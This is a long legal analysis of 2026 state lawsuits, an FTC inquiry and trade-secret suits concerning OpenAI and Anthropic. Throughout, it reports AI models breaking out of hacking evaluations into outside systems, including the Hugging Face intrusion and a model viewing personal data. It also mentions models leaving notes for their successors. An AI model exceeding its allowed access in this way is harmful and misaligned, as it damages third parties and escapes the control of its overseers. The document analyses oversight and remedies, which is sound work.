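While the two sides argued over which court should hear the case, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. On September 28, two weeks after news of the ruling, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from collecting young children's data without a parent's consent, and forbid misleading claims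 about the chatbot's safety and accuracy. He made other requests about ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

The request about new models relied on the break-ins and on similar incidents, such as an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. Uthmeier also cited OpenAI's own calls for restraint, and his office wrote that the company and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." In a video, Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he had been sincere about slowing down.

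OpenAI did not join it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, according to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. He added that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, not for one company. This is a fair answer to the argument about the mast, because a company can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still object to stopping alone while its rivals carry on. Florida also has to establish that OpenAI broke state law, and Altman's views on policy do not show that it did.

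News reports differed on how far the order would reach. Stan described a halt to building models, whereas *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) described restrictions on how ChatGPT operates in Florida. Most of the requests fit Sutton's description, and a judge could grant those while refusing the request about development.

The Highlands County court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December, more than two months after Uthmeier filed it. On October 1, three days after the motion, OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT.

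### The other states

A much larger coalition of 42 states was already investigating OpenAI. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the company with the coalition's subpoena on June 12, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The coalition wanted records on advertising, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. It also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI promised to respond constructively and pointed to its existing protections, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). These topics all concern a product on sale, and the subpoena came a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

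The break-in led some states to ask about testing. In a letter dated August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, including Uthmeier, told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to preserve eleven categories of records, including any about earlier intrusions, notes that models had left for later versions of themselves, and staff complaints about testing safeguards. They demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control. The letter was a request with no court order behind it. Later in August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena about OpenAI's conduct before the break-in.

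Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14: Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Montana and Idaho. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits, used the same lawyers and shared long identical passages, but each filed in its own courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. They cite OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status and its unkept promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research as evidence that its concern for safety was a façade.

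Arkansas's complaint shows how the states extended their claims from the chatbot to frontier testing. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that the state is suing under two of its laws, one on deceptive trade practices and one on the online privacy of children and teenagers. It seeks $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, damages, and refunds. It also asks the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values. Iowa went further in one respect and made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate count.

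Iowa's fee arrangement with its lawyers may affect which of these requests end up in a settlement. Steven Blankinship, the state's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for a contingent fee. Such fees are normally a share of the money recovered, so the firm would earn more from a large payment than from an order about testing or outside monitors. The attorney general still decides which terms to accept.

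OpenAI's replies in October were mostly about teenagers. The company said that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that those under 18 need a parent's permission. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's statements that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity, and that the teenage version of ChatGPT reduces exposure to self-harm and violence. On agents, Pusateri said the company would keep sharing details of cases in which its AI had misbehaved. None of the eight courts appears to have ruled yet.

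### From a misleading claim to an order about model development

To get an order about unreleased models from a law on misleading consumers, a state has to establish a chain of points:

1. OpenAI told consumers that its products were safe and that it put safety first.
2. Those statements were misleading, because ChatGPT harmed people and OpenAI could not reliably control its models.
3. The violation is continuing or likely to recur, so a penalty for past conduct would not be enough.
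4. The statute lets a judge order whatever is needed to end the violation.
5. New models would bring the same danger, so OpenAI must not develop or test them until someone independent has checked its safeguards.

The opening claim is easier to prove for the chatbot than for OpenAI's internal testing. Lawyers who spoke to MLex (2026), a legal news service, disagreed about whether it works for testing at all. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology thought a state could compare what OpenAI writes about its safety practices, even in blog posts, with what it does. Such posts are not ordinary advertising, but Dong argued that safety is part of the brand OpenAI presents to consumers. There is some precedent for this, since California's highest court in 2002 allowed a consumer suit against Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories.

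The statements also have to matter to consumers. Courts usually treat vague praise, such as a claim that safety is core to a company's mission, as sales talk that nobody relies on. A promise of computing power for safety research is specific enough to be false, but few people would choose a chatbot because of it. Altman's candour about risk could also help OpenAI. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted him at the announcement of the suits as telling Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Bird meant to condemn the remark, but a defence lawyer could use it to show that OpenAI never promised perfect safety.

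### Whether the remedy fits the violation

Even if a state proves deception, the natural remedy is an order to stop deceiving people. OpenAI could comply by withdrawing its claims or adding a prominent warning, without changing its models. An order to halt model development therefore needs a further legal ground.

In a case brought by the state, Florida's consumer protection statute allows a judge to impose reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities and, in extreme cases, to dissolve a business. Florida courts have also sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a government asks for an injunction to enforce its laws, which removes one of the usual obstacles to a temporary order. But the statute's powers exist to deal with violations of the statute, which covers trade or commerce. It defines that term mainly as advertising, offering and supplying goods or services, and an internal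 test is none of these.

The states' best response is to rely on unfairness instead of deception. They could argue that OpenAI treats consumers unfairly by releasing models it cannot control, whatever it says about them. That theory would support requiring a safer design or an independent check before release. It is much weaker for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's customers were not the victims. Ian Reynolds, Hugging Face's AI policy manager, said the intruder had not read any datasets, models or other user records. Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that applying consumer law to an internal, non-commercial test was a "stretch" that a wise judge would reject.

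Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, was more optimistic. He noted that these statutes are most flexible when used by attorneys general, who do not have to connect each violation to a particular consumer. Alabama's law, for example, ends with a catch-all for any other unconscionable or deceptive act in trade or commerce. That removes the need to find a victim but does not make a security test a commercial act. Dots offers a better connection to commerce, because OpenAI now sells agents to the public. A state could argue that a company whose agents escape its own tests cannot honestly offer similar agents as safe. This argument supports conditions on selling agents more strongly than a ban on testing them.

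Florida's fallback is public nuisance, which a judge can order a defendant to end without finding that it deceived anyone. Dong and Raul both thought states might try this after a hacking incident, although Raul considered the Hugging Face breach a poor test case because it caused little damage beyond the cost of investigation and repair. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

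A ban on testing could also make the models more dangerous, because without evaluations like the one that led to the break-in, OpenAI would know less about a model's hacking ability before releasing it. Arkansas's request makes most sense as a demand for secure test environments that outsiders inspect before a dangerous test begins. An order could specify isolation from the internet, live monitoring and a named inspector. The requested ban on self-improving models is harder to turn into an order a company could follow, because researchers have no agreed measure of whether a model acts in line with human values.

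### Free speech

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will defend ChatGPT's answers as speech that the First Amendment protects. This defence is stronger against some requests than others. A judge can forbid false advertising with little difficulty because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. A ban on ChatGPT's use of the first person is riskier because it regulates the wording of conversations that may be truthful. Keeping every minor in Florida off ChatGPT would also stop teenagers from receiving lawful information.

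Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit over her son's death proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots. The judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. The case settled before an appeal court could decide the point.

A narrow order on testing seems less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because breaking into a server is not protected expression and a requirement to isolate a test environment does not restrict what a model may tell its users. A ban on developing any new model would be more vulnerable, since OpenAI could call it a restraint on future speech. The states' strongest evidence of deception concerns ChatGPT's conversations, where the speech defence is also strongest. That defence is weaker against their requests about testing, but those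 requests have little to do with consumers.

### One state's power over work done elsewhere

OpenAI is based in San Francisco and does not need to train or test a model in Florida to sell it there. A state may regulate what companies sell within its borders even if this forces them to change how they work elsewhere. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all of that pork came from farms in other states.

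By that reasoning, Florida could perhaps require an outside safety check on any model that OpenAI offers to Floridians. An order that stopped OpenAI from training any model anywhere, even one never offered in Florida, would be much harder to defend. The pork rule also came from a law that California voters had approved, whereas Florida is asking a county judge to derive a rule for AI laboratories from a general statute. Penalties are also limited, because the Supreme Court has held that a state generally may not punish a company for what it did to people in other states.

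Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims in parallel. One judge might accept a monitor whom another rejects, or allow a test that another forbids. OpenAI could respond by following the strictest order everywhere, which would give one state national influence, or by withholding some products from that state. Withholding products might protect the state's consumers but would not change testing in California.

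### The Meta precedent

The states have a recent success to imitate in New Mexico's 2023 lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms. In 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. In August a judge added $567 million in relief, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, for a total of $942 million.

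This approach avoids some of the difficulty of proving that a platform injured a particular child. The state compares the company's public assurances with what the company knew, so internal research and staff warnings become central evidence. OpenAI's internal critics could therefore matter more in these cases than in any retaliation claim of their own.

Also in August, Meta settled similar claims by nearly every state and agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Levy puts the settlement at $18 billion, while Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives $16.7 billion. Meta quickly urged its competitors, which were not bound by the measures, to adopt similar ones. Consumer law can evidently force a large technology company to change a product. But Meta changed services that children were already using, so the settlement does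 not show that a court would supervise the development of a product nobody had bought.

Litigation is also slow. New Mexico waited more than two years for its penalties, and on the same timetable Florida would get a verdict in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so a final judgment about one model would come long after OpenAI had released its successors. The temporary injunction is therefore very important to Florida's attempt to control development.

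### What the penalties could cost OpenAI

ChatGPT was bringing in about $2 billion a month when Florida sued, according to *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026). At that rate, New Mexico's $375 million in penalties would equal less than six days of revenue, and the full $942 million about two weeks. OpenAI spends more than it earns, but investors who value it at hundreds of billions of dollars could cover a bill of that size.

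But New Mexico has only about 2.1 million people, while Florida and the eight other states together have about 47 million, so the table scales up the payments in the Meta cases by population.

| Basis | Payment per resident | Total for the nine states | Equivalent in ChatGPT revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's national settlement of $18 billion | About $53 | $2.5 billion | Five weeks |
| New Mexico's penalties alone | About $175 | $8.3 billion | Four months |
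| New Mexico's penalties and further relief | About $440 | $21 billion | Ten months |

These figures are illustrations, since juries will not set penalties by population. The statutes set penalties per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state. If 20,000 such users counted as one violation each, the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation would be $200 million, or three days of OpenAI's revenue. If a court counted a million misled Floridians, the maximum would be $10 billion, or five months of revenue. Some of the October suits seek up to $50,000 per violation, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Judges can award less than the maximum, and the Constitution limits penalties that are grossly disproportionate to the wrong.

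The private suits add to OpenAI's potential liability. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI litigation, unofficially counted around 80 injury and state suits against the company in the United States by mid-October, and argued that the potential damages made bankruptcy worth considering. Bankruptcy is possible if several large verdicts arrive together, but a series of settlements over several years seems more likely, given how the Meta litigation ended.

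A large penalty would still be an imprecise way to influence frontier testing. Penalties under these laws grow with the number of people a company misleads, so OpenAI could reduce its potential penalty by making fewer promises or keeping children off the product. A reckless internal test does not increase the penalty unless it makes a statement to consumers false. These laws could also lead companies to publish less about their safety practices, because a state can compare each published commitment with the company's conduct.

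### What OpenAI changed, and when

Private suits began well before the state cases. According to Ortutay's *OpenAI Faces 7 Lawsuits Claiming ChatGPT Drove People to Suicide, Delusions*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning his suicide. Lawyers filed seven more cases on November 6, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025). Four concerned suicides and three concerned delusions. All seven involved GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm and agreeable.

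| Date | Legal pressure | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | The Raine family sues | Promises parental controls |
| September 29, 2025 | | Releases parental controls |
| November 6, 2025 | Seven more private suits | |
| January 2026 | | Starts to estimate users' ages and apply teenage settings |
| February 2026 | | Withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida sues; 42 states issue a subpoena | |
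| August 2026 | 15 attorneys general ask for a halt to hacking tests | Introduces ChatGPT for Teens; pauses some frontier training |
| September 28, 2026 | Florida asks for an injunction | Halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight more states sue | |

The parental controls are the clearest case of legal influence. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued, citing recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises as a reason for sharing its plans then, and released them about a month later. The company may already have been working on them, and 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about harm to children the day before the suit. Still, the timing and OpenAI's explanation suggest that the deaths, and the litigation and publicity that followed, at least brought the release forward. Florida's suit could not have prompted the controls, which had existed for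 eight months when it was filed. Its complaint quotes OpenAI's page about them as an example of misleading reassurance.

GPT-4o is a less certain example. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT three months after the seven suits, but said it did so because very few people still chose it. Both the lawsuits and the low use may have mattered, since each would have made the model easier to retire.

ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stronger safeguards and parental controls, is more plausibly a response to the state cases. OpenAI released it about two months after Florida's suit and the 42-state subpoena, and cited its protections for teenagers when the eight states sued. But private suits were continuing, and Meta settled its child-safety cases in the same month. OpenAI has not publicly attributed the product to any of these pressures. The state cases probably contributed, though the company might well have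 released something similar without them.

These changes restrict the models that consumers use, and some may prevent serious harm, but none affected frontier testing. A parental control, for example, does not restrict an unreleased model in a hacking test.

The August letter is the most likely to have affected testing, because it addressed the same danger as OpenAI's reforms and came before some of them were public. But the attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop a particular kind of hacking evaluation, whereas the company paused training and extended its monitoring. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to act without any letter, since its models had just broken into another company. Anthropic halted its own cybersecurity tests that summer, although the letter was not addressed to it. The September halt to GPT-6.1 Astra can likewise be explained by the model's poor safety results.

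The letter's more certain effect was to oblige OpenAI to keep its records. A company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence, and a court can punish it for destroying any. After August 3, OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit. If Iowa's count on agent testing survives a motion to dismiss, the state can demand those records and question the people who ran the tests.

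## Federal consumer protection: the FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the day eight states sued OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory demands for documents. Unlike the state cases, a single FTC order could cover the whole country. But the FTC is still gathering evidence and has not sued either company.

### From a news report to demands for testimony

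The FTC opened the inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in later, so the disclosure cannot have prompted the inquiry. The inquiry became public on September 30, when the New York Post reported it and an FTC spokesperson confirmed it without giving details. A day earlier, leading AI companies had signed a pledge with President Trump to police their own development. In *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, Walker (2026) describes the pledge's terms as similar to the companies' existing practice.

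Early reports disagreed about the role of METR, OpenAI's outside auditor for the Hugging Face incident. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) listed it among the organisations under investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), CBS reported only that the FTC planned to request information from METR. The CBS version fits the law better. The FTC Act covers companies that operate for their own or their members' profit, so it normally excludes genuine charities, but the FTC can still demand evidence from them.

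The October demands run to more than 50 pages each. They cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and records of the companies' privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic told prospective investors that its demand also covered data protection and product safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). These records would suit a deception case because the FTC could compare what the companies told customers with what happened. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

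On October 26 the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not identify them (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). In its prospectus, published the same day, Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected to keep facing more government scrutiny than its rivals. The FTC does not appear to have announced any charges, settlement or findings by early December.

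The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new body through which the Trump administration deals with AI companies. In October the force told the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. The FTC Act contains no such duty, so the FTC cannot require this of a company that is not already under an order. But a company that reports an incident to the force is also informing the head of an agency that can investigate the company. That could make companies less likely to ignore the instruction, but also more guarded in what they report.

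### The two tests in section 5

The FTC can bring a case under section 5 for deception, unfairness or both. Deception requires a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do. Under the same statement, the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group, such as teenagers, from that group's point of view.

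The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of safety claims. A factual claim also implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. If a developer advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers without testing it, the advertisement could be deceptive even if the chatbot later turned out to be harmless.

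A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The injury is usually financial or physical, and a small loss counts as substantial if enough people suffer it.

The word "likely" matters for frontier AI because the dangers that most worry safety researchers may be improbable in any one test but enormous if they happen. In its 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records through file-sharing software, the FTC held that a low probability of harm could be enough if the possible harm was large. A federal appeals court doubted this when it put the order on hold, writing that something with a low likelihood is not likely. The court later struck down the order on another ground and left the question open. If the court's doubts are right, the FTC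 would struggle to challenge a test as unfair when it had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster.

### A worked example: the broken safety promise

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent to businesses. On its product page, the developer promises that staff monitor every test of the agent's hacking ability and stop any test in which the agent reaches the internet. But the developer leaves the monitoring off for some tests to save time. During one of these, the agent reaches the internet and breaks into a stranger's server.

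The deception case is strong. The developer made an express claim about its current practice, and the claim was false from the first unmonitored test, well before the break-in. A business deciding whether to let the agent into its network would reasonably care whether the developer can control it. The FTC could therefore sue even if no model had escaped. The developer's best defence would be that customers never saw the claim or did not rely on it, and that defence would be stronger if the claim had appeared only in a technical appendix.

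The unfairness case depends much more on the damage. The server's owner could hardly have avoided an attack it knew nothing about. The practice in dispute is testing without monitoring, and its only benefit was some saved time, although the developer could argue that testing itself is useful because a model's hacking ability is worth knowing before release. The FTC would probably win on both avoidability and benefits and still lose the case if the owner needed only a few days to repair the damage.

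Small differences in wording can decide whether a safety statement is specific enough to be deceptive. The statements in this table are invented:

| Statement | Deceptive if untrue? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Very unlikely | Nobody can check it, and few buyers would rely on it |
| "We aim to publish test results within a month" | Unlikely | An aim allows for failure, unless the company never had it |
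| "Our agent is safe to use on company networks" | Possibly | Buyers may take it to mean that the company has evidence |
| "Outside experts tested this model before release" | Yes | It is a fact about the past that documents can disprove |
| "We will not release a model that fails our hacking test" | Sometimes | A broken promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or let customers rely on it after abandoning it |

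The last kind of statement is common in frontier developers' published safety frameworks, most of which allow the developer to revise them. A developer that openly weakens a commitment before acting on the change has probably deceived nobody, but one that acts first and quietly changes the document afterwards faces more legal risk. In 2004 the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which had collected customers' data under one privacy policy and then applied a looser policy to the same data.

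Privacy policies are an encouraging precedent for enforcing safety commitments. No general federal law required websites to have a privacy policy, but since 2004 California has required commercial sites that collect its residents' personal data to post one. Once a company had a policy, the FTC could treat it as a promise and sue the company for breaking it. California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which the FTC could treat the same way. The requirement would also make it harder for a developer to avoid liability by promising nothing.

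Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the inquiry could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. He starts with the false instructions about internet access that Anthropic gave a model in its misconfigured hacking tests. But section 5 protects consumers, so the tests would support a deception claim only if Anthropic had also told customers or the public that the tests were isolated.

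OpenAI's July announcement about Hugging Face left out what an OpenAI team had noticed in May, so a reader could have thought that the company had only just found the problem. Such an omission can be deceptive if it makes the rest of a statement misleading. But OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, and the FTC would have to show that the missing fact mattered to customers. The internal messages that the agency can now demand would help establish who knew about the May warning when OpenAI wrote the announcement.

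### Harm to people who are not customers

Hugging Face did not rely on OpenAI's marketing in deciding how to secure its servers, so deception law addresses the break-in only indirectly, through what the incident revealed to OpenAI's own customers about the company's safeguards.

The FTC has won unfairness cases over harm to people who had never dealt with the company. Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques without properly checking that they owned the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw money from strangers. In 2010 a federal appeals court held Neovi responsible, although most of the victims had never dealt with it. In 2009 another appeals court upheld a judgment against Accusearch, which sold other people's telephone records. The federal act also covers practices "affecting" commerce, a broader category than the advertising and supply of goods or services on which the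 Florida statute focuses. An internal test that damages another company's servers probably affects commerce.

The remaining difficulty is showing that consumers were injured. Neovi's victims lost money from their own accounts, whereas the 2026 break-ins mostly harmed businesses and exposed little personal information. In one of Anthropic's cases, Almazora reports, a model took administrator control of an outside system and viewed one person's personal data. The FTC has long counted small businesses as consumers when someone cheats them in a purchase, but treating a software platform as the injured consumer of a company that sold it nothing would go further. The agency could argue that the platform's users were the consumers, or that more such tests were likely to cause worse harm. The statute would easily cover the harm if a model emptied bank accounts or shut down a hospital.

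### What the FTC can obtain

A company that objects to a civil investigative demand can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and defying the court's order would be contempt. The company and the FTC usually negotiate which documents the company must produce and by when, so a 50-page demand can take many months to satisfy.

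If the FTC finds a violation, it usually negotiates a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years and can require much more than an end to the false claim. In 2020, for example, the FTC accused Zoom of promising users end-to-end encryption that it did not provide. Zoom agreed to set up a comprehensive security programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years. A developer that had misdescribed its test safeguards could similarly agree to monitor its tests and admit outside inspectors. The states suing OpenAI have to persuade judges that consumer law permits such terms, whereas the FTC can often get a company to accept them in a settlement.

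A company that refuses to settle has some protection against vague orders. The appeals court struck down the LabMD order in 2018 because the FTC had told the laboratory to make its security reasonable without specifying what to do. An order to "test models safely" would have the same defect. An order that required live monitoring of every hacking test and a test environment with no route to the internet would be much easier for the FTC to defend.

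The FTC has little financial leverage over a first violation, which does not normally bring a civil penalty. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the agency could not use its injunction power to recover consumers' losses. The FTC can still seek refunds, but the process is slower because it must first win its own administrative case and then prove to a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

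Violating a consent order can be very expensive. Facebook paid nothing when it settled FTC charges over its privacy promises, in an order that became final in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. That is about two and a half months of ChatGPT revenue at OpenAI's mid-2026 rate. A consent order on testing could therefore give a developer a strong financial reason to keep its safeguards on, even if the order itself imposed no fine.

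### The FTC's earlier AI inquiries and orders

The FTC has investigated OpenAI before. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand in which the FTC asked the company about false statements that ChatGPT made about real people, a software bug that had exposed some users' payment details, and how the company assessed risks before releasing a new model. More than three years later, the FTC has announced no charge or settlement. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review investigations inherited from the previous administration, so the agency may have dropped this one without announcing it.

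In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. They included OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not Anthropic. The agency asked how they test for harm before and after release, make money from users' engagement, and enforce their own age limits. It used a power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. The report was still forthcoming in June 2026, when Ferguson said that it could give lawmakers better evidence and would inform the agency's enforcement, according to Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*. He signalled that the agency would be cautious at first. (A separate FTC study, on AI partnerships, was about competition.)

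The FTC obtained an order against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing service could generate customer reviews. Its 2024 complaint alleged that the review tool helped people deceive shoppers and was unfair. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency claimed that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled without admitting liability and agreed to stop offering the tool. The order also imposed the compliance, record-keeping and reporting duties typical of FTC settlements, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*.

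The ban lasted about a year. Ferguson had dissented from the case as a commissioner, and in December 2025, with him as chair, the commission cancelled the order. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, this was the agency's first action under a part of the AI Action Plan that directed it to reconsider orders that burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that the complaint never showed a violation. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review made with the tool, or that Rytr knew of one, and it gave no evidence of likely injury. Ferguson had argued that the complaint's theory would also condemn makers of pencils, printers and anything else someone might use to create a false advertisement.

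This reasoning would help a frontier developer whose customers misuse a general-purpose model, but would do little for OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins, because the companies' own models attacked real systems during the companies' own tests. Both companies have described the results in public. The commissioners also wrote that they would continue to act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. They cited the order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a robot lawyer and paid $193,000. Under Ferguson, the agency has also settled with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in independent tests.

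DoNotPay and Workado had made specific claims about products on sale, and evidence could show that the claims were false. A case against a frontier developer would be most likely to succeed if it challenged the same kind of claim. Any resulting consent order on testing might not last, even if its nominal term ran into the 2040s. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order, and a change of commissioners or policy could end this one too.

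### Whether compelled answers are oversight

Obtaining documents and testimony could itself be a form of oversight, because the companies have controlled most of what outsiders know about the break-ins. OpenAI reportedly dictated the terms of its outside audit. A company can ignore a letter from members of Congress, but ignoring an FTC demand risks a court order, and executives who lie under oath commit a crime. The FTC's lawyers could compare OpenAI's account of the May warning with the messages staff sent at the time, or ask who at Anthropic checked that its test environment was offline. Executives who expect such questions also have a reason to make sure their company's next public safety claim is accurate.

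The FTC Act also allows the agency to share documents from its inquiry with state attorneys general who promise to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. That evidence could strengthen the states' cases against OpenAI even if the FTC never brings its own.

The contrary view is that an inquiry changes little unless the company expects it to end in a remedy. In its 2023 demand, the FTC asked OpenAI how it assessed risks before release, but OpenAI's testing still failed badly in 2026. The FTC generally keeps its evidence confidential, so customers and independent researchers cannot use it to judge a model. The agency also employs mainly lawyers and economists, who would need outside experts to judge whether a test environment was secure. Ferguson has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, but Walker reports that he also accused AI firms of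 trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics. OpenAI and Anthropic made their main known changes to testing and training by the end of August, about six weeks before the demands, and neither attributed them to the FTC. Anthropic's warning about design changes shows that its lawyers consider a remedy possible, but companies list many unlikely events in their risk factors. The FTC may still have learned more about the incidents than the public has. The inquiry would influence safety conduct if a company changed its testing because of what it had to disclose, or signed an order requiring the change.

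Requiring METR to hand over its notes and correspondence could also make outside evaluation harder, because developers may be less willing to speak frankly to METR or give it sensitive records. The FTC could reduce this risk by demanding the underlying documents from the developers and asking evaluators only for what the developers cannot supply.

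## Trade-secret law: xAI's suits against OpenAI and California

A developer that gives sensitive records to a regulator or outside evaluator usually wants them kept confidential, and trade-secret law supports that. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has relied on the same law in three lawsuits. In 2025 it sued a former engineer and then OpenAI over alleged trade-secret theft, and at the end of that year it sued California over a law on training data.

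### The former engineer

xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had been planning to move to OpenAI, on August 28, 2025. xAI's complaint against Li made four claims: breach of his confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, violation of California's law on computer access, and fraud. It accused him of stealing its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

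Five days later, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Li had three business days to hand over his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files. He also had to list everywhere he had kept them, answer written questions under oath within a week, and testify within ten days. Until xAI confirmed that its information was gone, he could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff.

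Li faced a possible criminal case, and his lawyer objected that parts of the order might force him to incriminate himself. Lin let him raise that objection against handing over devices and answering questions, but not against the bans on working and communicating. Civil courts may therefore learn the least from people suspected of thefts serious enough to interest prosecutors.

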